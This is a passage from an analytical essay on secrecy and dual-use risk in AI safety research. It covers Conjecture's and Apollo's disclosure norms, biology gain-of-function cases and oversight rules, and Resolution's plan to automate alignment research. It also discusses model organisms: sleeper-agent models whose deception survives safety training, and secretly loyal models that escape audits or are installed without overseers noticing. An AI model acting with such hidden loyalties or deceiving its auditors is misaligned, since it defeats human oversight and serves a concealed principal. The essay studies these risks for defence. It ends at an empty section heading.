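Leahy, the coordinator, chose the label for each new project with the project's leader. Any employee could ask for the project to be secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show a good reason not to. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities were supposed to start as secret. Opening a secret project required the agreement of all its members. Making an open project secret later was harder than starting it as secret, since whoever proposed the change had to persuade Leahy and usually the project leader as well. The rules deliberately favoured secrecy because an organisation can publish a secret result later but can't take back what it has already published.

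Within the company, the rule was "need to know". People could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, but nothing more, and ideally nobody would know how many secret projects there were unless they had to. Conjecture justified this with a calculation. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, and they do so independently, the probability that all of them keep it is

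p^n

If 30 people are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them keep a secret is 74%. That falls to 21% if they are each 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. With five people who are each 95% reliable, it is 77%. These figures assume that people act independently, which they don't, since one careless team can make everybody careless, but telling fewer people is clearly safer.

Under Conjecture's policy, staff signed nondisclosure agreements and shared secrets by word of mouth where they could. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case his colleague Gabriel Alfour would judge. The policy's attached guidance advised staff not to brag to romantic partners, because then everybody would have to worry about everybody else's partner. Conjecture acknowledged that the policy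 could be emotionally hard on employees, especially those whose social life was mostly at work. It preferred not to hire people who struggled to keep secrets, but recognised that isolated and stressed people are more likely to leak.

Conjecture also asked its staff for "meta-honesty", meaning that they should be open about the fact that they were hiding things. They didn't have to bring it up, but if someone asked directly, they should say that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why. An employee at a conference could mention that Conjecture had secret projects, even if the employee wasn't on one. This is stricter than Christiano's own practice, which allows lying to protect a secret. But the attached guidance weakens it by recommending that staff usually avoid implying that there are any infohazards and talk about their other work. As a result, an outsider who doesn't know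 to ask may leave thinking that Conjecture has no secrets.

The policy may no longer apply to anyone. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The company's website has carried a slightly edited version of the policy, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), with no notice of withdrawal. The edited version leaves out the names of people Conjecture had been considering as outside reviewers, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, though it still refers to a list of trusted sources. It has no rule for what happens to the secrets if the company closes. Former employees may still have to honour their nondisclosure agreements.

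### What an outsider could check

The two policies differ a good deal in detail.

| | MIRI (2018) | Conjecture (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Someone at MIRI must explicitly decide to release a result; the announcement names no particular person | The coordinator and project leader choose the label; publishing a closed project also needs its members and trusted outsiders |
| Default | Most results stay internal | Secret if the project might advance capabilities; otherwise case by case |
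| What staff may say | The general aims of the research, and results from work that MIRI has exempted or released | Details of public projects, and the fact that secret ones exist |
| How an outsider could detect abuse | Hardly at all, unless an insider speaks up | By asking the outside reviewers about projects that reach them; otherwise as at MIRI |

Conjecture's policy is clearer than MIRI's, and Conjecture published it, so outsiders could criticise it. But the reviewers would see a project only when its members wanted to make it public, so they would miss the secret projects, where abuse would be most likely.

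The penalties have a similar gap, because the policy punishes people who reveal a secret but not people who use a "secret" label to hide careless or harmful work. Conjecture expected reputation to enforce the rules between organisations, since anyone who leaked would lose the trust of a small field forever. That could work well against leaks, which tend to come to light. But if a company built a more powerful system under a secret label, outsiders might not find out, and its reputation wouldn't suffer. The preference for word of mouth makes this worse, because it would leave fewer records for a small group of auditors like the one Habryka recommends.

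### The toxin that wasn't so dangerous

Biologists have tested secrecy for longer than AI researchers have, and one of their cases went badly. In 2013, scientists at a public health laboratory that diagnosed botulism in infants reported a new type of botulinum toxin. It seemed to differ substantially from the seven known types, and existing antitoxins didn't seem to neutralise it. The scientists asked to publish without the genetic sequence, which could have helped someone make the toxin, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment yet.

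*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2019) points out that this severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment, which probably slowed that work. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they contradicted both original findings by showing that the toxin was less different than it had seemed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

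The scientists had withheld the sequence because they believed there was no antitoxin, and other laboratories needed the withheld material to find out that they were wrong. The same thing could happen in AI safety. If a team keeps a result secret because it thinks the result would speed up AI, the people best placed to correct a mistake in that judgment will usually be outside the team. MIRI's former research may be harmless by now, or may always have been, but outsiders have no way to judge.

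Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary suggesting that scientists may hold back dangerous findings partly to impede their competitors. This possibility matters for a company, whether or not it applies to the botulism researchers. A method that trains neural networks faster is both an information hazard and a trade secret. Conjecture could have kept such a method secret for good reasons, but a company that cared only about money would have done the same.

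Lewis and colleagues favour at least limited disclosure in this case because the worst outcome looked more like a new weapon of terror than a global catastrophe, but the case doesn't show that the sequence should have gone straight into a public database. They weigh another case differently. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added a gene to mousepox and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. The same modification might let smallpox escape its vaccine, which could threaten civilisation. Publication alerted people who then worked on smallpox drugs, but it also revealed the method to everyone else.

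### When secrecy works

Known cases probably make secrecy look worse than it is, because successful secrets mostly stay secret. One success that has become known followed the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The genome scientist Harold Garner and his team thought of inserting a genetic "barcode" into laboratory strains so that investigators could trace an attack. They realised that the idea might also help an attacker avoid detection, so they described it to a few government agencies and never distributed it widely. It's unclear whether the agencies ever used it.

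How much secrecy achieves depends on who might misuse the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, there is little point in hiding easy discoveries, which they probably know already. If there are many unsophisticated misusers, even an easy discovery may be worth hiding. Capability spillover looks more like the first case. The organisations that could use a new training method to bring AGI closer are mostly large AI companies full of experts, so a small team's secrecy delays them only if its idea is hard to find. Leahy knew from experience that secrets in AI may not last. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2, he built a setup to train a similar model in his dormitory room while still a student.

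Secrecy can also attract attention, particularly when it comes late. When people argue publicly about whether to publish something, others learn that it may be worth having. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which began a bioweapons programme because American officials were so worried about bioterrorism. This is a reason to decide early and quietly, as both MIRI and Conjecture tried to do. It is also a reason to keep quiet about having secrets, which is hard to combine with meta-honesty.

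The best choice will often be somewhere between publishing everything and telling nobody. The botulism researchers' mistake came to light because other laboratories got samples, without anyone having to publish a recipe. Among AI safety organisations, Apollo Research has rules for deciding what to publish, and Resolution plans to publish openly after a review.

### Safety results that stay inside companies

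The case against secrecy is stronger when the hidden result would make other people's AI safer. In an online discussion of what AI companies publish, one participant said that much of their safety research concerns scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. These methods also help build more capable systems, so companies probably don't want to share them by default. Another participant suggested that a trusted intermediary could decide which details were safe to pass on, but didn't know whether anyone could separate the safety part from the rest.

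The formula for the dual-use ratio shows what is at stake. The invented method A added 2 points to the chance of success and sped AI up by 4 months, for a net effect of +0.8 points when each month cost 0.3. Suppose that a leading company develops method A and keeps it to itself. Only its own systems become safer, so the gain falls to a quarter, or 0.5 points. Because the company is one of the leaders, half of the acceleration remains, which is 2 months. The net effect is now

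0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 points

Secrecy has turned a good project into a slightly harmful one. This result depends on the fractions, and a small nonprofit that never builds large models might cause almost no acceleration if it kept the method to itself. With the same fractions, secrecy improves the net effect of the harmful method B from −0.4 to about −0.33 points. Keeping method B secret is better than publishing it but worse than not working on it, which would have a net effect of zero.

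Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, avoids a line of research altogether if she thinks it would increase risk, rather than pursuing it in secret. She publishes the vast majority of her work, and what she leaves unpublished is mostly early ideas that she hasn't developed. Some biologists have made a similar choice after the fact. In the 1990s, US Army scientists accidentally created a virus strain that resisted a potential treatment. They destroyed the whole experiment in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, and never wrote it up.

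This policy is attractive because it leaves few secrets to leak and outsiders have to take less on trust. But Kosoy has to judge the risk before she has done the research, which Soares thought very difficult. The policy may also bring back the flinching MIRI was trying to eliminate, since a researcher who drops every worrying idea could drop the one that would have solved the problem. And it only works if the dangerous research is optional, because someone who believes that safety depends on a hazardous project can't follow Kosoy's rule without giving up on safety too. For most projects, though, it seems better than doing risky work and hiding it, and organisations should probably consider it before they label research secret.

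### Trusting work that nobody sees

Kosoy doesn't think secrecy disqualifies an organisation. She thinks it's fair to judge safety organisations by what they publish, and she compares hidden work to management overhead. Donors would rather all their money produced something visible, but an organisation that spends some of it on things they can't see can still be the better one. Judging organisations by their publications is a sensible way to assess how productive they are, but it's less helpful for assessing how safe they are, because an excellent published paper is no evidence about an organisation's unpublished projects.

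Secrecy also makes it harder for people inside to show outsiders that they have integrity. Another commenter on Hubinger's announcement warned that people who accept the wrong secret can't give the true reasons for their beliefs, and may find talking to outsiders too much effort because they fear letting something slip. If a researcher can't state the relevant beliefs, outsiders can't apply Habryka's test, which compares those beliefs with what the researcher does.

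An organisation with a secret research programme therefore needs other grounds for trust, such as its public work, its founders' reputations or the word of someone who has seen the secret work. MIRI had been publishing for years before 2018. Conjecture was only months old when it published its policy and, like any new organisation that starts with secret work, had had much less chance to earn trust.

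## Building harmful models in order to study them

MIRI and Conjecture worried mostly about who should hear their ideas. Some safety researchers must first decide whether to build something harmful, because what they want to study won't exist otherwise. A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a harmful trait, such as a tendency to deceive people, so that they can study the trait. Biologists use the term for species such as fruit flies and mice, which they study to learn about other animals.

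### The case for building them

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, and his colleagues argued that researchers should deliberately produce the failures the group feared most, in which a model deceives its developers or its training process. They pointed out that there was hardly any strong evidence about such failures, and they did not want to wait for them to occur. Researchers could then find out how the misalignment arises and whether they can remove it, as discussed in the podcast interview *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024).

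The best-known example came in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to act as "sleeper agents". *Artificial Organisations* (2026), which applies the same approach to groups of AI systems, notes that the deceptive behaviour persisted despite safety training. This result gave developers a reason to stop relying on that kind of training to remove deception.

Model organisms also make it possible to measure how well a defence works. Suppose a company audits 100 models for hidden disloyalty and they all pass. Either the models are fine or the audit is useless, and the company can't tell which. Now suppose researchers build 20 models that they know to be disloyal, and the audit catches 12 of them. The company learns that the audit catches about 60% of models like those, so it can work out what a pass is worth. If it thought a new model had a 2% chance of being disloyal, and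 the audit never raises false alarms, the chance after a pass is

0.02 × 0.4 / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98) ≈ 0.8%

An audit that caught 95% would bring the chance down to about 0.1%. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and nobody can estimate them without some models they know to be bad.

The 60% might not apply to a real attacker's model, which could be quite different from the researchers' 20. *Artificial Organisations* points out that biologists value model organisms because they can control the experiment, not because the organisms are typical of nature. One reader of Hubinger's post doubted that model organisms, at least early ones, are strong evidence of what will happen in the wild, but still thought them a good place to start. Another wrote later that this kind of experiment had proved very fruitful. These views are compatible, because a single model organism that gets past a defence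 shows that the defence can fail, even though a defence that catches them all could still miss a harmful model in the wild.

A harsher critic likened the approach to testing atomic bombs in order to prepare for nuclear proliferation. The comparison is unfair for small models, which couldn't do much damage if they leaked. It becomes fairer as models become more capable, because a very capable model with a harmful goal might do harm without anyone misusing it.

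### Apollo Research's norms

Apollo Research evaluates AI models for the risk of catastrophe, often as paid work for other organisations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which it published that November, it acknowledges that its research may sometimes pose risks if the wrong people get access to it. It has several rules for dealing with this:

- It does not and never will "actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior".
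- It considers the plausible benefits and risks before every experiment, and goes ahead only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.
- It starts every new project at the most private level, and anyone who wants to make the project more open has to justify it.
- It shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical, and redacts it from publications.

The ban on training for catastrophic behaviour is meant to apply however useful the experiment would be, which makes it easier to trust than a promise to weigh each case. Anything less than catastrophic falls under the rule about benefits and harms, and Apollo itself decides how to weigh them.

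The word "clearly" makes that second rule stricter than it may look. Researchers pick the experiments that seem most valuable, and some of those seem valuable only because somebody overestimated the benefit or missed a risk. A rule that allowed any experiment with a positive estimate would therefore allow a good number of harmful ones. Requiring a margin excludes some of them, but also excludes a few good ones.

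Apollo's privacy default is also broader than Conjecture's, which made a project secret from the start only if it might advance capabilities. But in its published norms, Apollo doesn't define "catastrophically dangerous" or say who decides whether an experiment is allowed. Apollo describes these as only some of its norms, so its internal rules may be more precise.

Apollo also refuses payment that depends on its findings, and keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation away from evaluations of it. These sensible rules make Apollo's results more believable, but they are less help in deciding whether it should build something harmful, since researchers can be too keen on an experiment without having any money at stake. The security certifications Apollo is working towards can show that it handles sensitive material properly, but not that a particular experiment was worth doing.

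### Secret loyalties

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues ask researchers to build additional harmful models. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular principal's interests without telling the people who run, audit or use it. The principal could be a state, a company or an executive at an AI company.

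The definition leaves out accidents. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, though it looked a lot like one. The definition also leaves out loyalties that a company declares openly. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with those.

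*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty. A narrowly activated model acts on it only after a particular signal, such as a password, while a broadly activated one examines every interaction for chances to help its principal. Action space breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from giving one fixed response to using its own judgement to choose whatever would help most.

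As an invented example, take an office assistant that is secretly loyal to a software supplier.

| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | When someone types a certain phrase, it recommends the supplier's product | When someone types the phrase, it works out how best to help the supplier |
| **Any situation** | It looks out for good moments in every conversation, but only ever recommends the product | It looks for chances to help the supplier in every conversation and decides what to do about them |

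Researchers have built narrow versions, but they don't yet know whether current methods can produce broad ones. The paper calls for research to find out.

Researchers studying secret loyalties have a good reason to want actual models to examine. Someone searching for an unknown backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on, has little idea what to look for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a secretly loyal model, by contrast, must somehow distinguish its principal from everyone else and give that principal's interests special weight. Auditors could search for this inside the model, but they first need to learn what it looks like, so the essay recommends building models with artificial loyalties and examining them. The argument is strongest for broad loyalties, which would also be the most dangerous to build.

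Models with secret loyalties can already escape some audits, according to Kwon and colleagues.

### What Kwon and colleagues recommend

The authors ask researchers to build model organisms across both dimensions, test existing defences on them, investigate which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, check whether safety monitors can be compromised, and learn to detect and remove loyalties after training. They also ask researchers to release the model organisms as shared infrastructure, under "responsible disclosure standards". The summary doesn't specify what those standards would require.

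AI companies should protect the training process like any other target an attacker might want to reach, and their internal audits should test whether a model favours particular principals. Access to training should follow "zero-trust" rules, under which nobody, including executives, gets in merely because of who they are. Governments should invest in evaluation methods now, buy AI from several suppliers, and get their testing tools from someone other than the maker of the system being tested.

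The limit on executives is the most interesting of these proposals because a company's security rules often assume that threats come from outsiders or more junior staff, not from senior management. If a model has a secret loyalty, its principal might be a senior manager. Colleagues would also tend to let a well-regarded founder of a safety-focused organisation into the system without asking many questions, so a good reputation makes the rule more necessary. The rule is hard to enforce because an executive can usually replace an engineer who refuses a request. Enforcement would probably require records of who changed what, stored where the executive can't edit them and read by someone the executive can't dismiss.

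None of these protections for companies requires building a harmful model. A company could restrict access to training right away, for example. Model organisms are necessary for testing whether an audit would catch a loyalty that got into a model despite the protections.

### Do the two positions conflict?

Apollo promises never to train certain harmful models and starts all its work in private. Kwon and colleagues want people to build harmful models and share them. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when one considers how much harm a particular model could do.

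Whether to build a harmful model depends on how capable it is, how broad its harmful trait is, and what it can access. A small, freely available model that praises an imaginary company whenever it sees a password is hard to describe as catastrophically dangerous. Apollo's ban therefore wouldn't apply, and Apollo could build the model if the experiment were clearly worthwhile. But one of the most capable models in the world, trained to look for any opportunity to help one general take power, ought to fall under the ban even if it never leaves the laboratory.

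Kwon and colleagues' agenda covers the range from narrow to broad loyalties, and the summary gives no point at which researchers should stop. Apollo has a stopping point but hasn't published where it is. So the two positions are compatible for narrow loyalties in small models, but they probably conflict at some point as the loyalties become broader and the models more capable, and an outsider can't tell where.

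Apollo's use of the word "actively" leaves another gap. A team might train a model to pursue an ordinary goal and find that it has become dangerous as a side effect. The ban may not cover this case because the team didn't intend the behaviour, but the rule about benefits and harms would if the risk was foreseeable.

The disagreement about sharing is more straightforward. Apollo's rules require anyone who wants to release a model to argue for it. Kwon and colleagues treat release as the goal, because research groups can compare defences properly only if they test them on the same models. Apollo might release the same model, but only after considering whether it should. Apollo's default is safer because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies. It also requires little extra work when the model is small and the case for sharing is obvious.

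### Publishing the study but not the recipe

A reader commented under the authors' summary that this seemed like "a very dual use technology". One of the authors, speaking only for themselves, agreed. The author thought it good, and arguably necessary, to make convincing prototypes of secretly loyal models, but bad to explain how to make them. Researchers could therefore build the model organisms and publish what they learned from them, but not the method for making them. The author wanted defences to be mature by the time real attacks arrived and knew of no better way than testing them artificially, an answer the reader called "fair enough".

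It is a sensible compromise but an awkward one, because researchers are normally expected to describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. How much this matters depends on what the researchers claim to have found.

| Claim | What another team needs to check it |
|---|---|
| This audit detects the loyalty in this model | The model, and eventually a description of the loyalty |
| Safety training doesn't remove the loyalty | The model, in a form that the team can train further |
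| A loyalty like this is easy or cheap to install | The method |
| This audit works on secret loyalties in general | Many models, preferably made by different teams in different ways |

So the compromise works well for testing defences, provided that the researchers share the model as well as the paper. Withholding information can even help, since an audit isn't a fair test if the auditor already knows what the loyalty is. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* comes from a research event that worked roughly like this. The organisers, Apart Research and Formation Research, gave participants small ready-made model organisms, and the author chose to test audits on them.

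If the researchers publish only the study, other teams have to trust them about nearly everything. The botulism case shows how that can go wrong. Sharing the model is like sharing the samples that exposed the mistake in that case. It carries some risk, since an expert might learn something about the method by examining the model, but less than printing instructions would.

The compromise fails for claims about how easy the attack is, because outsiders would have to take the researchers' word for them, and researchers who want attention for a threat have some incentive to make it sound easy. These are some of the most important claims for policy, since a company has much more reason to restrict its executives' access if one person could install a loyalty in an afternoon than if it would take a large team a year. It would be better to give the method to one or two independent teams, who would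 repeat the work in private and publish only whether it succeeded. Navaie found no independent replication in ten published alignment papers, so this would require the field to replicate secret methods considerably more often than it appears to replicate public ones.

The compromise also conflicts with the authors' own goal of building "reproducible" model organisms. If that means other people can build them from scratch, somebody has to write down how to do it.

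Withholding the method probably gives little protection against states and AI companies, which could find a simple method for themselves. It gives more protection against a single employee who has access to training but no research team. Such a person is a realistic threat, so the compromise is worth keeping.

### Who does the building

This work already involves more people than those who wrote the paper. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes projects that two of the writers offer to mentor at MATS, a programme that trains people in AI safety research. Some of the projects examine how broad a loyalty researchers can create, and how someone could install one without human overseers noticing. The mentors meet each fellow for one or two hours a week. At the Apart and Formation event, participants could audit models they were given or, in another track, build their own.

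This lets more people test more defences, and a field that confined the work to three trusted organisations would repeat the same mistakes. But spreading the work also weakens an argument that safety-focused organisations often rely on, that hazardous research is safer in careful hands. Even if the fellows are all careful, outsiders now have to trust a selection process and a weekly meeting, not just the reputations of a few well-known researchers.

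*Why Formation Research Is Working on Secret Loyalties* explains how Formation Research came to build the first models with secret loyalties. The organisation works on preventing extreme concentrations of power, and the paper's author chose the project partly because of the problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, and partly because of personal fit. These criteria are good for finding useful work, but none of them measures the harm that the work could do, so an organisation that uses them needs a separate check for that.

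### How biology reviews such work

Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, is a closer biological comparison than fruit flies. Ron Fouchier's group made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, creating a more dangerous organism in order to understand a threat. Researchers build secretly loyal models for the same reason. In 2012, the American dispute was about whether to publish the work, after the viruses already existed. The rules the US government has written since then apply much earlier in the research process.

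The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), issued in May 2024, combined three older policies. It covered certain federally funded research on pathogens and toxins from the proposal onwards, and required people to keep assessing the risks because experiments can have unexpected results. Researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies all had duties, but the policy put most emphasis on the institutions, which had until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

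On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for the old rules. The replacement policy arrived more than ten months after the deadline.

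That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An experiment like Fouchier's would very probably qualify. Those consequences for society explicitly include information hazards.

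Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding, but only after a review meant to ensure that it doesn't lead to any of them.

| Stage | Who reviews | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The lead researcher and a group at the institution with at least five qualified members, none with a conflict of interest | The researcher states in writing whether the work may be dangerous; if so, they analyse the risks and benefits |
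| Before funding | The funding agency and a single national review body | The body examines a full assessment and a safety plan, and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days |
| During the research | The researcher continuously, and the institution at least once a year | If the work may have become prohibited, the researcher stops at once and reports it within 24 hours |
| At publication | Journals, if they choose | The government suggests stricter review than usual |

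Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A researcher's violation may also count against their employer, so institutions have a strong reason to take the rules seriously.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work isn't risky. Random audits can catch people who never volunteered their work for review, whereas Conjecture's outside reviewers would have seen a project only when its members wanted to publish it.

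The policy describes this body as an "independent third-party" reviewer, which slightly overstates its independence. It is independent of the scientists it reviews but not of the government, since federal agencies set it up, officials sit on it alongside subject experts, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

The ban also has large gaps. It doesn't yet cover privately funded research, although the government is considering ways to extend it. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, even if somebody uses software to design a new pathogen, and the restrictions begin when a researcher proposes to make it. A separate group of officials will monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

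### Where the biology rules stand now

The new system isn't fully working yet. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to 16 November, still tells institutions to watch for that guidance. Projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had earlier identified as potentially dangerous remain on hold until the agency has its own rules.

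Scientists have given the policy a mixed reception. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear its vague wording will make the rules less clear. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Huxiu also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which is an odd disease to worry about most because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

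CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a deeper objection from the American professional society for microbiologists, which argues that banning whole categories of research will make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would prefer to invest in training and safer facilities. The society's objection is almost exactly the argument for model organisms in AI, that people can't defend themselves against something they aren't allowed to study.

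### Would outside review suit AI safety?

The checks on AI safety experiments described so far are much weaker. Apollo assesses its own experiments. In their summary, Kwon and colleagues ask for disclosure standards but don't propose that anyone outside a research team should approve a model organism before the team builds it.

Some machine learning researchers also have to fill in a checklist for the conference where they publish. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reproduces one. In it, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, or that the question doesn't apply. Under the guidelines, they should make a good-faith effort. The checklist is a useful reminder, but it comes after the experiment and covers only release, and authors assess themselves. It isn't comparable to a national body that advises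 on whether the work should be funded.

One argument for having such a body is that independent teams can all be fairly careful and still produce a bad result between them. Suppose that a certain model organism would do more harm than good, and that n teams could each build it. If each team has a probability q of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

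1 − (1 − q)^n

If ten teams each make this mistake 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 65%. A single reviewer with the same error rate would let the experiment through only 10% of the time.

However, wrongly rejecting a good experiment does more harm when a reviewer does it than when a single team does. If each of the ten teams has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the experiment, at least one will almost certainly run it, whereas a single reviewer's rejection stops them all. The suspended tuberculosis projects may be an example. Compulsory review therefore makes most sense for experiments where one mistake would be very bad, and least sense for small models with narrow traits, which researchers need in large numbers.

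A reasonable rule might require outside approval for broad loyalties in highly capable models and leave the rest to the research teams. Someone would have to define "broad" and "highly capable" in advance, or the AI rule would be as vague as the biological one. The 2026 biology policy at least offers a usable standard for likelihood. An outcome counts as a real possibility if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it technically possible and highly unlikely.

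Enforcement would be harder than in biology. The American rules work because the federal government pays for much biological research and can stop paying. That threat wouldn't affect a safety nonprofit funded by private donations. Its donors could require review as a condition of their grants, which would be a fairly easy improvement. An AI company that pays for its own experiments has no such donor, and AI companies are also the organisations most likely to have models capable enough to need review.

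## Resolution's plan to automate alignment research

Resolution is a nonprofit that intends to have AI systems do much of the work of alignment research. It was founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Its only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which could therefore insist on outside review.

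### The organisation and its money

Resolution launched as Sequent. Two weeks later Geoffrey Irving, who leads its research, announced the new name because a friend's startup was already using the old one. Irving helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, so he has already worked on one safety method that improved products. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

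Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley and others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A handful of research directors, reporting to Irving, will each run their own area, with a good deal of freedom over whom they hire and what they study. The founders want to keep the focus of small teams while sharing the costs of security, engineering and fundraising.

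In July 2026, Resolution announced a grant of $160 million. The base is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others, and the remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. It took six weeks to go from the first conversation to confirmation. The grant is more than 25 times what MIRI raised in 2020, though it will presumably last for several years. If the early work succeeds, the founders hope to raise at least ten times as much.

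They chose not to join an AI company, partly because they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They also want to be free to raise the alarm loudly if they find only obstacles.

### Theory as a filter

The founders want to automate alignment research because they think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, before people working at their usual speed have learned how to align it. They argue that if AGI is possible, so is automated alignment research, since AGI could do it, though perhaps not before the AI systems become misaligned. They decided to start now because coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) had improved quickly since late 2025, and models had begun to settle open problems in mathematics, including a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

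Resolution's founders concede that models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. An automated system can therefore produce a lot of work that only looks like progress. To guard against this, Resolution's researchers and their AI systems would develop a theory of how an alignment method behaves, test the theory's predictions in experiments and then revise it. The founders think "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is promising.

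To see why two checks could matter so much, suppose that one in a hundred AI-generated ideas is good, and that each check passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. After one check, about 8% of the surviving ideas are good. After two, 45% are. This depends on the checks making different mistakes, because a second check that passes the same bad ideas as the first adds nothing.

Debate between AI systems is one area where Resolution wants to use both theory and experiments. A theorist might prove that training by debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so it plans to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then change how people train real systems to bring the assumptions closer to true. Experiments would have to show whether they are close enough.

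Much of the automation will be more mundane. Resolution mentions prompts for coding agents, and tools that let one model check its work against a model from another family. Effective Altruism's job listing *Research Engineer* describes a "research automation" track that covers AI assistants and experiment management, and nothing in the description is specific to alignment.

### The spillover objection

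Richard Ngo, whose criteria for judging alignment research appeared earlier, raised this problem in 2026, after Resolution had withdrawn a job offer to him. He argued that building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher that Resolution's plan could produce a lot of capabilities progress. During the interviews, he had given the founders a document about his worries over automating alignment research, but he hadn't pressed them on how they would avoid this problem.

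Ngo had supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and someone asked in reply whether it wouldn't increase capabilities in the same way. The question is a fair challenge to his consistency, but it doesn't defend Resolution, because both kinds of research could be risky. An interpretability finding also speeds up AI only after someone works out how to use it, whereas an automated researcher could work that out itself and, like an employee, can be moved to another project.

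Resolution's research could also spill over in the older way. The founders hope a better understanding of deep learning will soon lead to changes in post-training, the stage at which companies turn a raw language model into a product. RLHF was an earlier change to post-training.

The best defence of the founders' plan is that AI companies are already automating capabilities research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. A nonprofit's software would add little to that acceleration. AISI's *Technical primer* warned in November 2026 that faster progress could outrun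 people's ability to assess risks and develop safeguards. That risk makes faster alignment research more valuable.

This is the inevitability argument again, and as with RLHF, it reduces Resolution's credit as well as its blame. AI companies might also use automated researchers for alignment anyway, and Anthropic has started to. Resolution's claim to be doing something different therefore rests much more on theory, which the companies have neglected, than on automation.

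Resolution has made two public commitments that bear on spillover. It plans "no large training runs", so it won't train a frontier model itself, but researchers can develop an automated researcher without a large training run. It also intends to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review". In its launch announcement, Resolution doesn't say who will do the review, what standard they will apply, or whether they can stop a project as well as a paper. Conjecture at least named a coordinator, and Apollo stated that benefits must clearly outweigh harms. Resolution is new and may still be writing its rules.

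### Automating the measurable part of alignment

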